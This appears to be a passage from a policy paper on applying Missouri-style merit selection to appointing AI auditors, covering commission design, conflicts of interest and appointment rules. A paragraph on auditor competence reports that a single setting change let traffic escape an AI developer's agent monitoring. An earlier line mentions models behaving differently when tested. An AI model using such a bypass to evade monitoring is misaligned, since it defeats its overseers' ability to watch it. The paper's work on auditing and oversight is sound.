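Litigants have also raised Ware's objection in court, claiming that lawyers-only elections violate the principle of one person, one vote. In *The Power of Attorneys* (2022), Reger found that all three federal appeals courts to consider the question had upheld the elections, though for different reasons. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In the Kansas case, the trial judge dismissed the claim, relying on the fact that the commission has "only one function", to screen applicants for one court. The Tenth Circuit affirmed.

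Kansas had already lost a case about another closed electorate. Delegates from farm bureaus, granges, livestock associations and similar groups used to elect the State Board of Agriculture. In *Hellebust v. Brownback* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found this method unconstitutional and stopped further elections until the legislature changed it. Judge Lungstrum noted in a later order that the appeals court had upheld the decision.

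If experts elect some members of an American commission for AI auditors, and the commission only draws up shortlists, the Kansas judicial commission is a helpful precedent. If the commission also writes audit standards for a whole industry, as California's would have done, it more closely resembles the Board of Agriculture. Appointing the experts would avoid the legal challenge, which is to closed elections.

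### Who could elect the experts for AI

The bar meets three needs of the Missouri Plan, and no group in AI meets all of them. Its members can tell a good candidate from a bad one, few of them depend on any single litigant, and its membership list shows the state who can vote.

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious candidates because they understand the systems. But nobody licenses them, and a professional society is a poor substitute for a bar association. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, elects its officers, but its membership is voluntary and covers all of computing. If any researcher could vote, one company's employees could also easily outvote everyone else. Winning the seat in southern Missouri took 253 votes, and one large AI developer employs several times that many technical staff.

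The rules could exclude current employees of developers, but that would also exclude much of the field's practical knowledge. It would still leave former employees who own shares, and academics who rely on developers for grants or computing power. A researcher with no such ties could be an excellent commissioner, but it is hard to find an electorate that would reliably choose one.

Security professionals come closer. Some of their certificates require an exam and years of experience, and ISC2, which awards one of the best known, lets its members vote for its board. Banks, hospitals and governments employ them, so most don't depend on AI developers for a living. They are used to looking for ways a system could fail under attack, which helps in judging an auditor. But their training prepares them better to assess whether a model could be stolen than whether it would help someone make a biological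 weapon, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Accountants could hold an election almost immediately, since every state already licenses them. They have long experience evaluating evidence, staying independent and dealing with clients who don't want bad news. But most know little about AI models, and some of their firms will want to sell AI audits. An accountant on the commission could have to judge an application from their own firm or a competitor.

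Kansas addresses a similar conflict by barring members of its commission from becoming candidates for the Supreme Court while they serve and for six months afterwards. An AI version of the rule should cover the commissioner's firm as well as the commissioner, and six months would be rather short for a business that can wait a year for a valuable contract.

Insurers have the best financial reason to want strict auditors, because an insurer that relied on an audit may have to pay for the damage if the auditor overlooked a serious danger. They are the nearest equivalent to the lawyers on the other side of a case. Because insurers are companies, someone would have to decide how to count their votes. If each had one vote, insurers that cover no AI risks could outvote those that do. If votes were weighted by premiums, two or three large firms might control the seat. Insurers also have a less admirable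 reason to favor severe auditors, whose findings could help them refuse claims.

Advocacy groups, unions and consumer organisations could speak for people who use AI or suffer from its mistakes. Their expertise varies widely, and some take money from developers or their shareholders. They have no common membership, but a legislature could list the organisations entitled to vote, as Kansas did for its Board of Agriculture, where some kinds of farm group needed at least 100 members to send delegates. With a threshold that low, a company could gain a few votes by funding new organisations.

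Elections are therefore plausible for security professionals and accountants, but much less so for the other groups. Even those two groups should hold only a minority of seats, because neither knows enough about AI models to fill the bar's role in Missouri alone. Researchers and public-interest members would have to be appointed, and the commission would then need several appointing authorities. New York's arrangement is a better starting point than Missouri's because it divides the appointments without relying on a professional electorate.

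Reformers disagree about whether legislatures should help appoint commissioners. *Choosing State Judges* (Bannon, 2018) recommended bipartisan commissions with non-lawyer members and a diverse set of appointing bodies. Stith and Root opposed giving the legislature any of Missouri's citizen seats, arguing that the parties would fight over them. But Missouri has the bar to balance the governor, which an AI commission would lack. Some partisan argument over appointments seems acceptable if it keeps one official from appointing a majority.

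It is harder to find an equivalent for the chief justice as chair. A chief justice knows the job from experience and does not compete with the applicants for business, as a working auditor would. A retired auditor or a scientist from a government testing body could bring some of the same knowledge. Few people have yet retired from auditing frontier AI, so for some years the chair would probably be a government scientist. That person should not report to an official who already appoints other members.

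Missouri's terms may also be too long. A commissioner who began a six-year term in January 2020 would have joined almost three years before the release of ChatGPT and would still have been choosing auditors in 2025. Four-year terms would bring in commissioners with newer knowledge, but a governor could then fill all of his or her seats in one term, as in Kansas. Preventing capture would then require giving the governor fewer seats. Two or three out of seven would be safe by this measure, provided the governor did not also appoint the chair.

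Pay matters more for a commission that chooses AI auditors than for one that chooses judges. Missouri's unpaid members meet when there is a vacancy, and many lawyers can fit this around their practice. Members choosing AI auditors could have more technical material to read and appointments to make more often. If the seats were unpaid, people with rich employers would find it easiest to serve, and many of the richest employers in AI are developers or their suppliers.

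### Seats for developers

Developers know things that other commissioners would struggle to find out, such as which outside testers understood a model and which only ran a standard set of questions. They also know what access an auditor needs and what security an auditor must have before receiving a model's weights. Audits are still voluntary in most places, and a company might be more willing to accept an auditor chosen by a commission in which it had some say.

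The judicial plan offers a partial precedent, since the lawyers who elect commissioners will later argue before the judges those commissioners help select. Stith and Root quote a former commissioner who was not surprised that trial lawyers want a role, given how much time they spend in front of judges.

Giving seats to several developers would not create the balance that comes from seating trial lawyers who oppose each other in court, because developers are always the party under audit and all benefit from cheap, lenient audits. Where their interests differ, the result could be worse, because a company might support a lenient auditor for itself and a hostile one for a competitor. Two developers on a commission of seven would need only two allies to control the shortlist. Even a single developer's vote could affect the applicants, who would know that a future client was helping to decide whether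 they got the work.

The commission can draw on developers' knowledge without giving them votes. Some states let a judge sit on the nominating commission as a non-voting member, according to Stith and Root, and developers could have a similar role or simply comment on applicants in writing. Joseph Colquitt, a scholar of nominating commissions whom Ware quotes, proposes that outside groups send information to the commission as a whole rather than meet members privately. For AI auditors, the comments should be public and limited to competence, security and conflicts of interest. Applicants should also have a chance to answer them, because a developer may call an auditor "difficult" for being thorough.

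Businesses that buy AI, such as hospitals and banks, need to know whether the frontier models they use are safe, but they usually cannot find out for themselves. California's draft put these customers in the same two seats as developers. A seat reserved for customers, closed to anyone whose company also sells AI or holds a large stake in a developer, would bring in commercial experience from businesses that have to rely on the audit.

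## Screening candidates for competence and for ties to parties or developers

A nominating commission has to narrow its applicants to a shortlist of three. Stith and Root recount that in 1953, more than fifty lawyers sought three new judgeships in Jackson County, Missouri. The commissioners had to judge which applicants would make good judges and which owed favors to people who might later appear in court. A commission for AI auditors would have the same two tasks, with far fewer qualified people to choose from.

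### How a judicial commission screens applicants

An application for a judgeship typically covers the lawyer's education, practice, important cases, writing and disciplinary record, and lists references. Commissioners can call the references, but they may learn more from judges and opposing lawyers whom the applicant did not choose. They then interview the strongest applicants. Missouri's commission holds these interviews in public.

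Stith and Root expect the lawyers on the commission to assess competence and experience, and the citizen members to assess character and whether the applicant understands a judge's role. Bannon wants every commission to have clear criteria and to publish data on the diversity of applicants and nominees. Outsiders could then compare the two groups to see whether a commission keeps rejecting the same kind of candidate.

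Party affiliation is harder to screen for. Missouri does not require voters to register with a party, so a commissioner may not be able to look it up. Asking applicants about their approach to judging doesn't help much, because they tend to offer the same platitudes whatever they believe, as Fitzpatrick argues in *The Politics of Merit Selection* (2009). Work for a party is easier to observe and gives some indication of how a judge will rule. Commissioners who care about case outcomes therefore have a reason to consider party, even if nobody mentions it at the interview.

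### Three rules about party

States have tried to keep party politics out of the courts by telling commissions to ignore party affiliation, by banning judges from party activity, and by requiring a balance between the parties. These rules work at different stages and can have opposite effects on who gets appointed, though people often confuse them.

Missouri's commission is supposed to ignore party. Stith and Root call it nonpartisan rather than bipartisan, because its members do not represent parties and it has no quota to fill. They think this makes the commission and the court less likely to split along party lines. But nobody can check whether the commissioners considered party. Fitzpatrick cites Charles Blackmar, a former judge of the state's Supreme Court, who wrote that some Missouri commissions made a practice of naming two members of the governor's party and one from the other.

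Missouri's constitution also forbids judges chosen under the plan to donate to a political party, hold office in one or take part in a political campaign. The ban applies only after appointment, so a lawyer who has raised money for Democrats for twenty years can still become a judge.

Delaware's constitution required partisan balance on the state's main courts. When a lawyer named James Adams sued over the rule in 2017, no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats on each court, and on three of them, including the state Supreme Court, the remaining seats had to go to the other major party. Adams, who had left the Democratic Party to become an independent, argued that this violated his freedom of association, and a federal appeals court agreed. In *Carney v. Adams* (2020), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not bring the case because he had not shown that he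 was ready to apply for a judgeship, so it did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

A balance rule is easier to enforce than an instruction to ignore party, since anyone can count the judges from each party. But it requires the commission to ask applicants about party, and a strong candidate can lose because the vacant seat must go to the other party. In Delaware, independents could not sit on those three courts, although they might seem obvious choices for a court meant to be above party.

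### What donation records show about Missouri's nominees

Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wanted to know whether commissions that are supposed to ignore party produce balanced shortlists. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, supported his research. He obtained a list of 108 appellate nominations in Missouri from 1995 to 2008 and searched federal and state records for the nominees' political donations. He found donations for 54 of the nominations. In 87 per cent of those, the nominee had given more to Democrats than to Republicans, although Democratic candidates won only about half the vote in Missouri's state and federal House elections over the same period. In total, nominees gave $316,010 to Democrats and $24,615 to Republicans.

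Tennessee records which party's primary elections people vote in, so Fitzpatrick could classify 87 of the 90 nominations there. In 67 per cent of them, the nominee had voted more often in Democratic primaries. Democrats again received about half of the general election vote.

The main problem with the Missouri figures is that they show party leanings for only half of the 108 nominations, those that went to political donors. The percentages imply that 47 of these went to people who mostly supported Democrats and seven to people who mostly supported Republicans. For all 108 to divide evenly, 47 of the 54 nominations of non-donors would have to have gone to Republicans. Fitzpatrick sees little reason to expect that, but he also warns that lawyers sometimes donate for professional reasons, so a donation is an imperfect guide to belief.

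The shortlists also varied with the governor's party. Under Democratic governors, 94 per cent of the Missouri donors favored Democrats, compared with 72 per cent under a Republican. In Tennessee, the shares were 82 and 54 per cent. The lower Missouri figure covers only 18 nominations, all made during Matt Blunt's term as governor, which began in 2005. If the commission's citizen members served their normal terms, all three were Democratic governors' appointees until late 2006, and two of the three were until December 2008. The tilt towards Democrats could have come from these members as easily as from the lawyers.

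Stith and Root replied with a different count of the same data. Of all 38 appellate nominees since 2002, whether or not they had donated, 28 per cent had given money to Democrats. On that basis, they wrote, one could argue that the nominees were more conservative than the voters. This calculation counts everyone who gave nothing as a non-Democrat, so it is no better as evidence. Stith and Root used it only to argue that the data were too poor to support any conclusion.

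They were more persuasive on how judges vote. A reporter for *Missouri Lawyers Weekly* analysed more than 250 of the state Supreme Court's opinions in 2007. At least two judges appointed by Democratic governors had sided with Republican appointees as often as with other Democratic appointees. A judge's past donations matter much less if they don't predict the judge's decisions.

Fitzpatrick (2017), in *The Ideological Consequences of Selection*, extended the comparison to 3,386 appellate judges who served in the fifty states between 1990 and 2010. He looked at judges who had taken office, whereas the earlier study covered everyone on the shortlists. In states with merit selection, the judges whose party he could identify from donations were 16 percentage points more Democratic than the vote in federal House elections, and 14.6 points more than the vote in state ones. The gap was smaller,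 or absent, in states that used partisan elections or let politicians appoint judges without a commission. It was larger where the bar chose any of the commission's members than where it chose none, but the gap did not grow with the number of members the bar chose.

He did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. About 60 per cent of the judges in commission and appointment states had made no donations, which leaves a large gap in the data. But Adam Bonica and Maya Sen, two political scientists, found a similar pattern after correcting for judges who don't donate. The tilt is probably real, although neither comparison shows that commissioners intended it.

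Fitzpatrick explains how a commission could produce left-leaning shortlists without being biased. American lawyers lean left as a group, so picking the best lawyers without regard to politics will tend to produce such lists. Similarly, if most people qualified to be AI auditors have financial ties to developers, a commission that ignores those ties will mostly nominate people who have them.

### Whether screened judges do better work

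Screening takes time and gives power to unelected people, so it ought to produce better judges. The law professors Choi, Gulati and Posner compared state supreme court opinions from 1998 to 2000. They found that later courts cited an appointed judge's opinion more often than an elected judge's, but that elected judges wrote many more opinions. Comparing different states at one time cannot show that the selection method caused either difference, because states with appointed judges may differ in other ways.

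Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, dealt with this by studying states that changed their selection method between 1947 and 1994. For some years after a change, judges selected under the old and new methods sat on the same court, with similar cases, the same pay and the same rules for keeping their seats. Ash and MacLeod compared how often later decisions cited each judge's opinions favorably. They could not make this comparison in Missouri, which had adopted its plan before the data begin.

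Judges chosen through a commission produced more widely cited work than colleagues who had won partisan elections. Judges who had won nonpartisan elections did too, partly because they handled more important cases. Ash and MacLeod found no change in citations when states moved from nonpartisan elections to a commission, but their estimate was imprecise.

The benefit may therefore come mainly from taking party labels out of the choice, which a state can do without a commission. Ash and MacLeod suggest that commissions learn more about candidates than voters do, but that the governor's role reintroduces some politics. Their measure, citations, shows whether other judges find an opinion useful, which is some evidence of skill, but not whether its author was impartial.

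### Testing an auditor's competence

AI auditors have no comparable record. The field is young and many reports are confidential, so a commission could not simply count how often others relied on an applicant's work. References would be less useful too, because the people who know an auditor's work best often work for the company the auditor examined.

Recent audits show that auditors need to be skilled at attacking safeguards. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from its coding tool. A user could change one setting to relabel the traffic and avoid monitoring entirely. An auditor who only read the company's documents, or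 ran a standard set of questions on the model, would probably have missed this.

A commission could test auditing skill by giving each applicant a practice system with hidden faults and a few days to examine it. It could compare how many faults each applicant found, how many false alarms they raised and how clearly they explained the risks. The exercise would need new faults each time, and its designers should not work for an applicant or a developer. The commission would learn more from this exercise than from an interview, and newcomers would have a chance against applicants with famous former employers.

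Few people could pass a competence test in every subject. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to add specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect most auditors to fill the gaps with subcontractors, while a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. The commission should therefore assess the lead auditor's judgement separately from the team's technical expertise. It should also ask who the main subcontractors are, since they may have ties of their own.

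### Ties that could influence an auditor

A judge's political party matters because parties care how cases are decided. An AI auditor's ties to developers are usually more direct than a judge's ties to a party, and they often involve money.

| Tie | How it could affect an audit |
|---|---|
| Shares in a developer | A bad report could reduce the auditor's own wealth |
| Consulting work | The auditor could lose other income, or have to assess advice it gave earlier |
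| Past employment | The auditor may feel loyalty or resentment towards former colleagues, or review its own work |
| A promised or hoped-for job | The auditor has a reason to please a future employer |
| Funding from a developer or its investors | The funder could decide not to renew a grant |
| Dependence on model access | The developer could deny the auditor access to its next model |
| Public stance on AI companies | The auditor may want the findings to support a position it has already taken |

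Some of these ties are much easier to remove than others. An auditor can stop consulting within a month, but five years of past employment at OpenAI will stay on their record. Shares in a listed company are easy to sell, but Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier developers are private, so former employees may struggle to sell at short notice. Holding an index fund that includes some of the listed companies is a weaker tie, and a commission could reasonably ignore holdings below a certain size.

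Payment by the audited company is also a tie, but it arises from how the audit is funded rather than from the applicant, so screening cannot remove it.

### Disclosure, cooling-off and disqualification

American accounting has rules for most of these problems. Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sets out the financial, employment and business relationships that impair an auditor's independence. For example, an accountant who owns shares in a client cannot audit it, even after disclosing them.

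Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board requires an audit firm to describe in writing every relationship that people might reasonably think affects its independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards. The firm must also discuss the possible effects with the audit committee of the client's board and confirm in writing that it is independent. The client's directors can then object to a tie that no rule specifically prohibits.

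For AI auditors, the statement should go to the nominating commission instead. A developer's directors may not object to an auditor who used to work for the company or hopes to work there, since a friendly auditor could benefit them. The annual update is worth keeping because ties change quickly in this field, for example when an auditor receives a job offer from a developer.

Brundage and colleagues adapt the accounting rules to a field where many experts own shares in developers. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose any stake. They also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

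The paper proposes letting recent employees of a developer work on a narrow technical part of the audit, but not lead it, where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. The audit could then still use their knowledge, but the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

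The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says that payment should not depend on the results. It also protects the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods. Such disclosures let a commission compare applicants, but it still has to decide which ties are acceptable.

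Charnock and colleagues consider evaluators who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. They recommend running these assessments continuously, so evaluators could spend months alongside the people whose work they judge. They suggest rotating evaluators between reviews to limit familiarity, and requiring them to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. If there are too few people to rotate, colleagues outside the developer could review the findings.

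The competitor part of that rule matters because an evaluator who hopes to work for Google could have a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, and a ban covering only jobs at OpenAI would not remove that incentive. California's AB 1405 imposes no waiting period after an audit, even for jobs at the audited company.

Dependence on developers for model access needs a different remedy, because almost every serious tester depends on them for it. Excluding these applicants would leave mostly people who had never examined a frontier model closely. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before an assessment begins, with a procedure for requesting more. If these rights also covered the developer's future models, an auditor would have less reason to worry about losing access after a critical report.

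### Opinions about AI companies

Many people who could audit AI developers have taken public positions on them. Some have signed letters calling for a pause in AI development, and others have argued that the risks are exaggerated. Each of the three rules about party suggests a way to handle this.

A rule requiring a balance of supporters and critics of AI companies would be the worst option. Delaware could check which party a person belonged to, but nobody keeps a register of who supports or criticizes AI companies, so applicants could claim whichever side the commission needed. The rule would also favor people who had taken a side over those who hadn't, just as Delaware's rule excluded independents.

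The commission should ignore candidates' opinions about AI in general, because an auditor who thinks governments regulate AI too little, or too much, can still report accurately on whether a company's monitoring works. But someone who has publicly said that a particular company's models are safe, or that its executives are liars, has a stake in the findings about that company and should not audit it. While they hold the post, auditors should not endorse developers or campaign against them. They must remain free to publish their findings and to criticise a company's conduct during an audit, or the restriction would protect the developers.

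### A hypothetical pool of forty applicants

Each of these ties could justify excluding someone, but a commission that excluded everyone with any of them would soon run out of candidates. In an invented example, 40 people apply to be lead auditors and the commission screens them against one rule at a time.

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 40 |
| Fails the test of competence | 12 | 28 |
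| Owns shares in a frontier developer | 8 | 20 |
| Worked for one in the past two years, or has a job offer from one | 5 | 15 |
| Earned consulting fees from one in the past year | 4 | 11 |
| Receives funding from one or from its investors | 4 | 7 |
| Relies on one for special access to models | 4 | 3 |
| Has campaigned publicly for or against AI companies | 2 | 1 |

One person remains, and the shortlist needs three. The exclusions compound, even though none of the rules is absurd and only the test of competence removes more than eight people. Six rules that each remove 30 per cent of the remaining candidates leave about 12 per cent of the original group.

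Ignoring the ties would be no better. Of the 28 competent applicants, 25 have a financial, employment or access tie to a developer. If the commission chose three of the 28 at random, there would be a 70 per cent chance that all three had such ties. Fitzpatrick makes the same point about lawyers, but this pool is much more lopsided.

Courts deal with a similar problem through recusal, in which a judge with a conflict steps aside from one case but still hears others. Stith and Root describe a West Virginia case in which the head of an energy company spent more than $3 million supporting a candidate for the state's highest court. The candidate won and later cast the deciding vote to overturn a multimillion-dollar verdict against the company. In 2009, the US Supreme Court ruled that he should have stepped aside because the probability of bias was too high. The ruling did not bar him from cases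 unrelated to the company.

Recusal would keep most of the hypothetical applicants eligible, because many ties involve only one developer. Suppose that 15 of the 25 people have ties to one developer, six have ties to two, and four have ties to three or more. The commission rejects those four and requires everyone else to disclose their ties and recuse themselves from work on those companies. That leaves 24 candidates, including the two campaigners, provided neither campaigner has taken a position on a particular company.

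The 24 candidates have 27 ties to developers between them. Suppose there are six developers and 12 of the ties are to the largest. Twelve candidates could then audit the largest developer, and an average of 21 could audit each of the others. Fewer might be eligible in practice, because a grant from an investor with stakes in several developers would count as a tie to each of them.

Recusal works less well for shareholders. Someone with shares in one developer could profit from a damaging report on its rival, so recusing them only from audits of the first developer does not remove the conflict. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. A commission could go further and bar anyone with shares in a frontier developer from leading an audit of any frontier developer. If six of the 24 candidates held shares, 18 could still lead audits. At least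 six of those 18 would have no tie to the largest developer, twice as many as the shortlist needs.

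## From shortlist to appointment: who makes the final choice

The Missouri Constitution's *Nonpartisan selection of judges* (1976) requires the governor to appoint one of the commission's three nominees within sixty days after the commission sends their names. If the governor does not, the commission makes the choice.

### Why the governor has a deadline

For its first 36 years, the plan set no time limit for making an appointment. In October 1953, the commission for Jackson County, which includes Kansas City, sent Governor Phil Donnelly three lists of three names for the county's new judgeships. He rejected all of them. Stith and Root recount that the commission sent the same lists twice more and he rejected them each time. The seats stayed empty for two years because nothing in the plan forced either side to give way.

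In November 1955 the county's lawyers elected a new commissioner who had campaigned on ending the standoff. The commission then rearranged the same nine names into three new lists, and Donnelly filled all three seats, though he regretted that there were no new candidates.

The rearrangement may have given Donnelly more choice. If he liked three of the nine candidates and all three were on one list, he could appoint only one of them. Once the commission had spread them over three lists, he could appoint all three. He may also just have been tired of the dispute.

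Missouri added the sixty-day limit in 1976. According to Missouri Courts, no governor has missed it since, so the commission has never had to use its power to appoint a judge in the governor's place.

A law with a default should also state when the deadline period begins and whether a late appointment is valid. Missouri's governor has 30 days to fill a vacancy on the state's Conservation Commission, after which the remaining members may fill it. In 2007 the governor appointed a member 38 days after her predecessor's term expired, and St. Louis Public Radio's *Legal questions raised over Blunt's commission pick* (2007) described the appointment as legally questionable.

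### The attempt to have a list rejected

That governor was Matt Blunt, a Republican, and he had a state Supreme Court seat to fill that same summer. Two of the commission's three nominees were Democrats. The third, Patricia Breckenridge, was an appeals judge whom Republican governors had twice promoted. Legal Newsline's *Gov. wanted another Roberts for Mo. SC, picks Breckenridge instead* described her as easily the most experienced of the three.

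Leonard Leo, a conservative activist at the Federalist Society, did not think Breckenridge was conservative enough. Andrea Bernstein reported what followed in On the Media's *Part 3*, a radio report based partly on emails that the Associated Press obtained through a legal settlement. Leo's side sent Governor Blunt's chief of staff, Ed Martin, research suggesting that she was soft on crime and might not firmly oppose abortion. Martin asked Leo to send Blunt an email that would look unsolicited. Leo wrote one, telling Blunt it would be appropriate "to return the names" if the candidates failed his scrutiny.

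When Leo heard that Blunt meant to appoint Breckenridge anyway, he warned Martin that conservatives would be furious and that the governor would lose re-election. Blunt appointed her but praised her only faintly in public, calling her "the best candidate of the three candidates submitted to me" (Dunn, 2008, *Nonpartisan Court Plan has faced long history of scrutiny*). A person familiar with his thinking told Bernstein that Blunt expected the commission to pick the worst of the three if he didn't pick the best.

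The default therefore constrained a governor who disliked his options and was under pressure from his own side. It would do less to constrain a governor who wanted a public fight. Scott Eckersley, then a lawyer in Blunt's office, and others told Bernstein that Leo's side hoped to use a rejection as leverage against the whole plan. A governor with that aim might accept a bad appointment to gain that leverage.

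### How a list shifts power

Economists call this kind of procedure a rule of *k* names, where *k* is the length of the list. *Balancing the power to appoint officers* counts the Missouri Plan among such rules, along with the methods that Brazil and Turkey use to appoint the heads of public universities. Barberà and Coelho found that when both sides act strategically, the balance of power depends on the length of the list, how the committee screens candidates, and who the candidates are.

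To see why, suppose each applicant has a position on a line from 0 to 10. The line could measure politics for judges, or leniency for auditors, from 0 for the most severe to 10 for the most lenient. The governor is at 8 and picks the nearest person on the list. The commission would like someone at 3. Six people apply, at 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8.

The commission wants 3, so it sends 1, 2 and 3, including 1 and 2 only to fill the list, and the governor picks 3. If the applicant at 1 withdraws, the commission needs another name, and the least bad choice is 5. It sends 2, 3 and 5, and the governor picks 5. The appointee is now two points closer to the governor, although neither side's preferences have changed and the list still has three names.

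| Rule | Commission's best list | Who is appointed |
|---|---|---|
| One name | 3 | 3 |
| Three names | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Three names, after applicant 1 withdraws | 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Four names | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Five names | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7 |
| Three names, but the governor may reject them and get three new ones | Any | 8 |

A longer list helps the governor only once the commission runs out of candidates it likes. Policy Exchange's *Reforming the Lord Chancellor’s Role in Senior Judicial Appointments* (2021) proposed letting the Lord Chancellor, the British minister responsible for the courts, choose the most senior judges in England and Wales from a shortlist, a change its foreword calls a modest step. Going from one name to three changes nothing in the example, but it could change a lot if the pool were smaller. The pool of qualified AI auditors is small, so whoever picks from the list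 would probably have more power over the choice than a governor has when appointing judges.

Blunt's list shows the opposite problem. If he was never going to appoint a Democrat, the three names left him only one choice. A commission can produce such a list on purpose, or by picking the three best applicants without thinking about how the governor will see them.

The right to reject a list gives the governor more power than it seems to. In the last row of the table, the governor can reject 1, 2 and 3 because the only new names left are 5, 7 and 8. If the commission puts 8 on the first list instead, the governor can appoint 8 immediately. Being able to reject one list and then receive three new names is equivalent to choosing from a list of six. Donnelly's rejections gave him much less power, since the commission could keep sending the same people.

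In 2008 Kenny Hulshof, the unsuccessful Republican candidate for governor, proposed that the commission give the governor lists of five nominees. The governor could reject two lists and then appoint anyone the state senate would confirm. A governor whose party controlled the senate could have treated the commission's lists as advice.

### What happens if nobody chooses

What a governor gains by rejecting the list also depends on what happens next. Suppose the list is 2, 3 and 5. Under Missouri's rule, if the governor does nothing, the commission appoints its favorite, 3, so the governor does better to appoint 5. If the governor could choose anyone after the deadline, it would be best to wait sixty days and appoint 8.

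If the seat stayed empty, the result would depend on who minded the vacancy more. A governor who preferred a vacancy to anyone below 6 would reject the list, and the commission would have to offer 7 or 8 or accept the vacancy. This is roughly what happened in Jackson County.

An empty seat is a particularly bad default for a watchdog, since the people it watches may prefer the vacancy. Missouri's campaign ethics commission once went more than 100 business days without enough members to meet. It dismissed at least 16 complaints as a result, according to The Pitch's *Missouri campaign watchdog is once again unable to function due to vacancies*. An AI developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would similarly benefit from a vacant auditor's post.

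Missouri's deadline for appointing judges applies to the governor, but a commission can stall too. Under the state's redistricting rules, if a party committee does not send its list of nominees in time, the governor may appoint anyone from that party and district, according to an opinion of the Missouri Attorney General (2001). That gives the committee a strong reason to meet the deadline. A similar rule for AI auditors would also give the governor's allies on the commission a reason to block agreement, so a neutral body such as a court would be a safer backup.

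The example treats the commission as one person, although four of Missouri's seven commissioners must agree. It also assumes that everybody knows where each applicant stands, and it ignores competence. Theorists are only beginning to fill these gaps, and *Shortlisting* (2026) still describes the subject as underexplored. But the main lesson does not depend on these details. A right to choose from a list gives little power if someone else controls the list and there are plenty of candidates.

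### An office, a licence or a single audit

Under the Missouri Plan, the governor fills a public office that one person holds for a fixed term. Choosing an AI auditor could also mean filling an office, but it could instead mean licensing auditors or hiring one for a single audit of one company. The plan suits some of these tasks much better than others.

The Missouri Plan best fits an office, such as a state chief auditor for frontier AI with a public salary and a five-year term. Several applicants seek one vacancy, and there is time to compare them. The governor also cannot know which companies will cause trouble during the next five years or what the auditor will find, so a governor who wants to help a particular developer has to guess which candidate would favor it.

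If a single chief auditor had a tie to a developer, nobody could lead that company's audit. With several officers, the others could still act when one had to step aside. If there were five, with five-year terms ending in different years, the commission would draw up one list a year. The hypothetical pool of 40 applicants left 18 people who could lead audits, which is enough for a list of three but not for many lists at once.

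Licences are a poorer fit because there is no vacancy to fill. Every applicant who meets the standard should get a licence. If three organisations qualified and the governor had to choose one, the state would turn away two good auditors in a field that has too few. A commission could still screen applicants, as California's could have done, but the shortlist and the governor's choice would have no purpose and could give a politician a lawful way to keep out a strict auditor.

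The plan works worst when each appointment covers a single audit of one company. The draft Great American AI Act calls for two audits a year, so six developers would need 12 appointments and 36 places on shortlists each year. Missouri allows sixty days for each choice, nearly three times as long as the METR staff member spent testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside.

A shorter deadline could fix the delay, but the larger problem is that the governor would know which company each appointee would examine. The governor could pick the most lenient candidate on the shortlist for a friendly developer and the strictest on the shortlist for its rival, and each appointment would look proper on its own. Missouri's governor has no such power over judges, because nobody applies to judge a particular lawsuit. Auditors should therefore be appointed first and then assigned to companies, perhaps by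 lottery.

### Appointing an organisation

When Blunt appointed Breckenridge, he knew who would hear the cases. An AI auditor is usually an organisation, so the people who impressed the commission may be gone a year later. A developer may hire the lead auditor, or an investor in a developer may buy the firm, while the organisation keeps the name the commission approved.

One option is to appoint an organisation together with a named lead auditor, and to require both to report important changes immediately. California's SB 813 requires annual reports on changes in funding, but an annual report could arrive months after the change. An organisation that gains a new owner or major funder should have to return to the commission for approval.

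A different rule is needed when a lead auditor leaves. If the departure ended the audit organisation's appointment, a developer could get rid of an unwelcome organisation by offering its leader a job. The organisation should be able to continue under a deputy while the commission reviews a permanent replacement. Cooling-off periods would help too, but they can't stop someone from leaving for an employer outside the industry.

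This is another reason to prefer an office. The commission can interview a person for the office, and that person can hire organisations for the technical work and replace any that lose their best staff. The public would still know who was responsible for the findings.

### Who should pick from the list

Whoever makes the final choice should not also control the commission. Joseph Colquitt, quoted by Stith and Root, regards a governor who appoints both the commissioners and the judges as the most blatant example of outside capture. The same problem would arise if a governor filled most of the commission's seats and an agency head whom the governor could fire at will picked from its list.

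Agency heads have some advantages. They can learn the subject, act quickly and be held responsible for a bad appointment. But they need developers' cooperation to run their programmes, and a quiet year looks like success. They may therefore prefer an auditor who avoids disputes, at least until something goes badly wrong, after which they may prefer one who looks tough.

A legislature is harder for one politician to control because many members have to agree. That also makes delay likely, so the default would matter more, and developers could lobby the members who held the deciding votes. It would be hard to hold anyone responsible for a poor choice. In the United States, Congress could not fill a federal office itself, but the Constitution lets it leave the choice of lesser officers to the president, a department head or a court.

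Attorneys general enforce the law against companies, and most American states elect theirs. An ambitious attorney general would have reason to choose a severe auditor whose findings could support a popular lawsuit. This might counter lenient audits, but the developer could then argue in court that the attorney general had picked the auditor to find fault, so the same official should not both choose the auditor and bring the case.

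Judges have less to gain from the choice than any of these politicians. They know little about AI, but the commission would already have tested the candidates' competence, so a court would only have to choose among three qualified people. The main drawback is that audits may lead to lawsuits, which the court that appointed the auditor might have to hear. If a different court heard them, a court would probably be the safest body to make the appointment for a state office, though voters could more easily hold an elected governor responsible.

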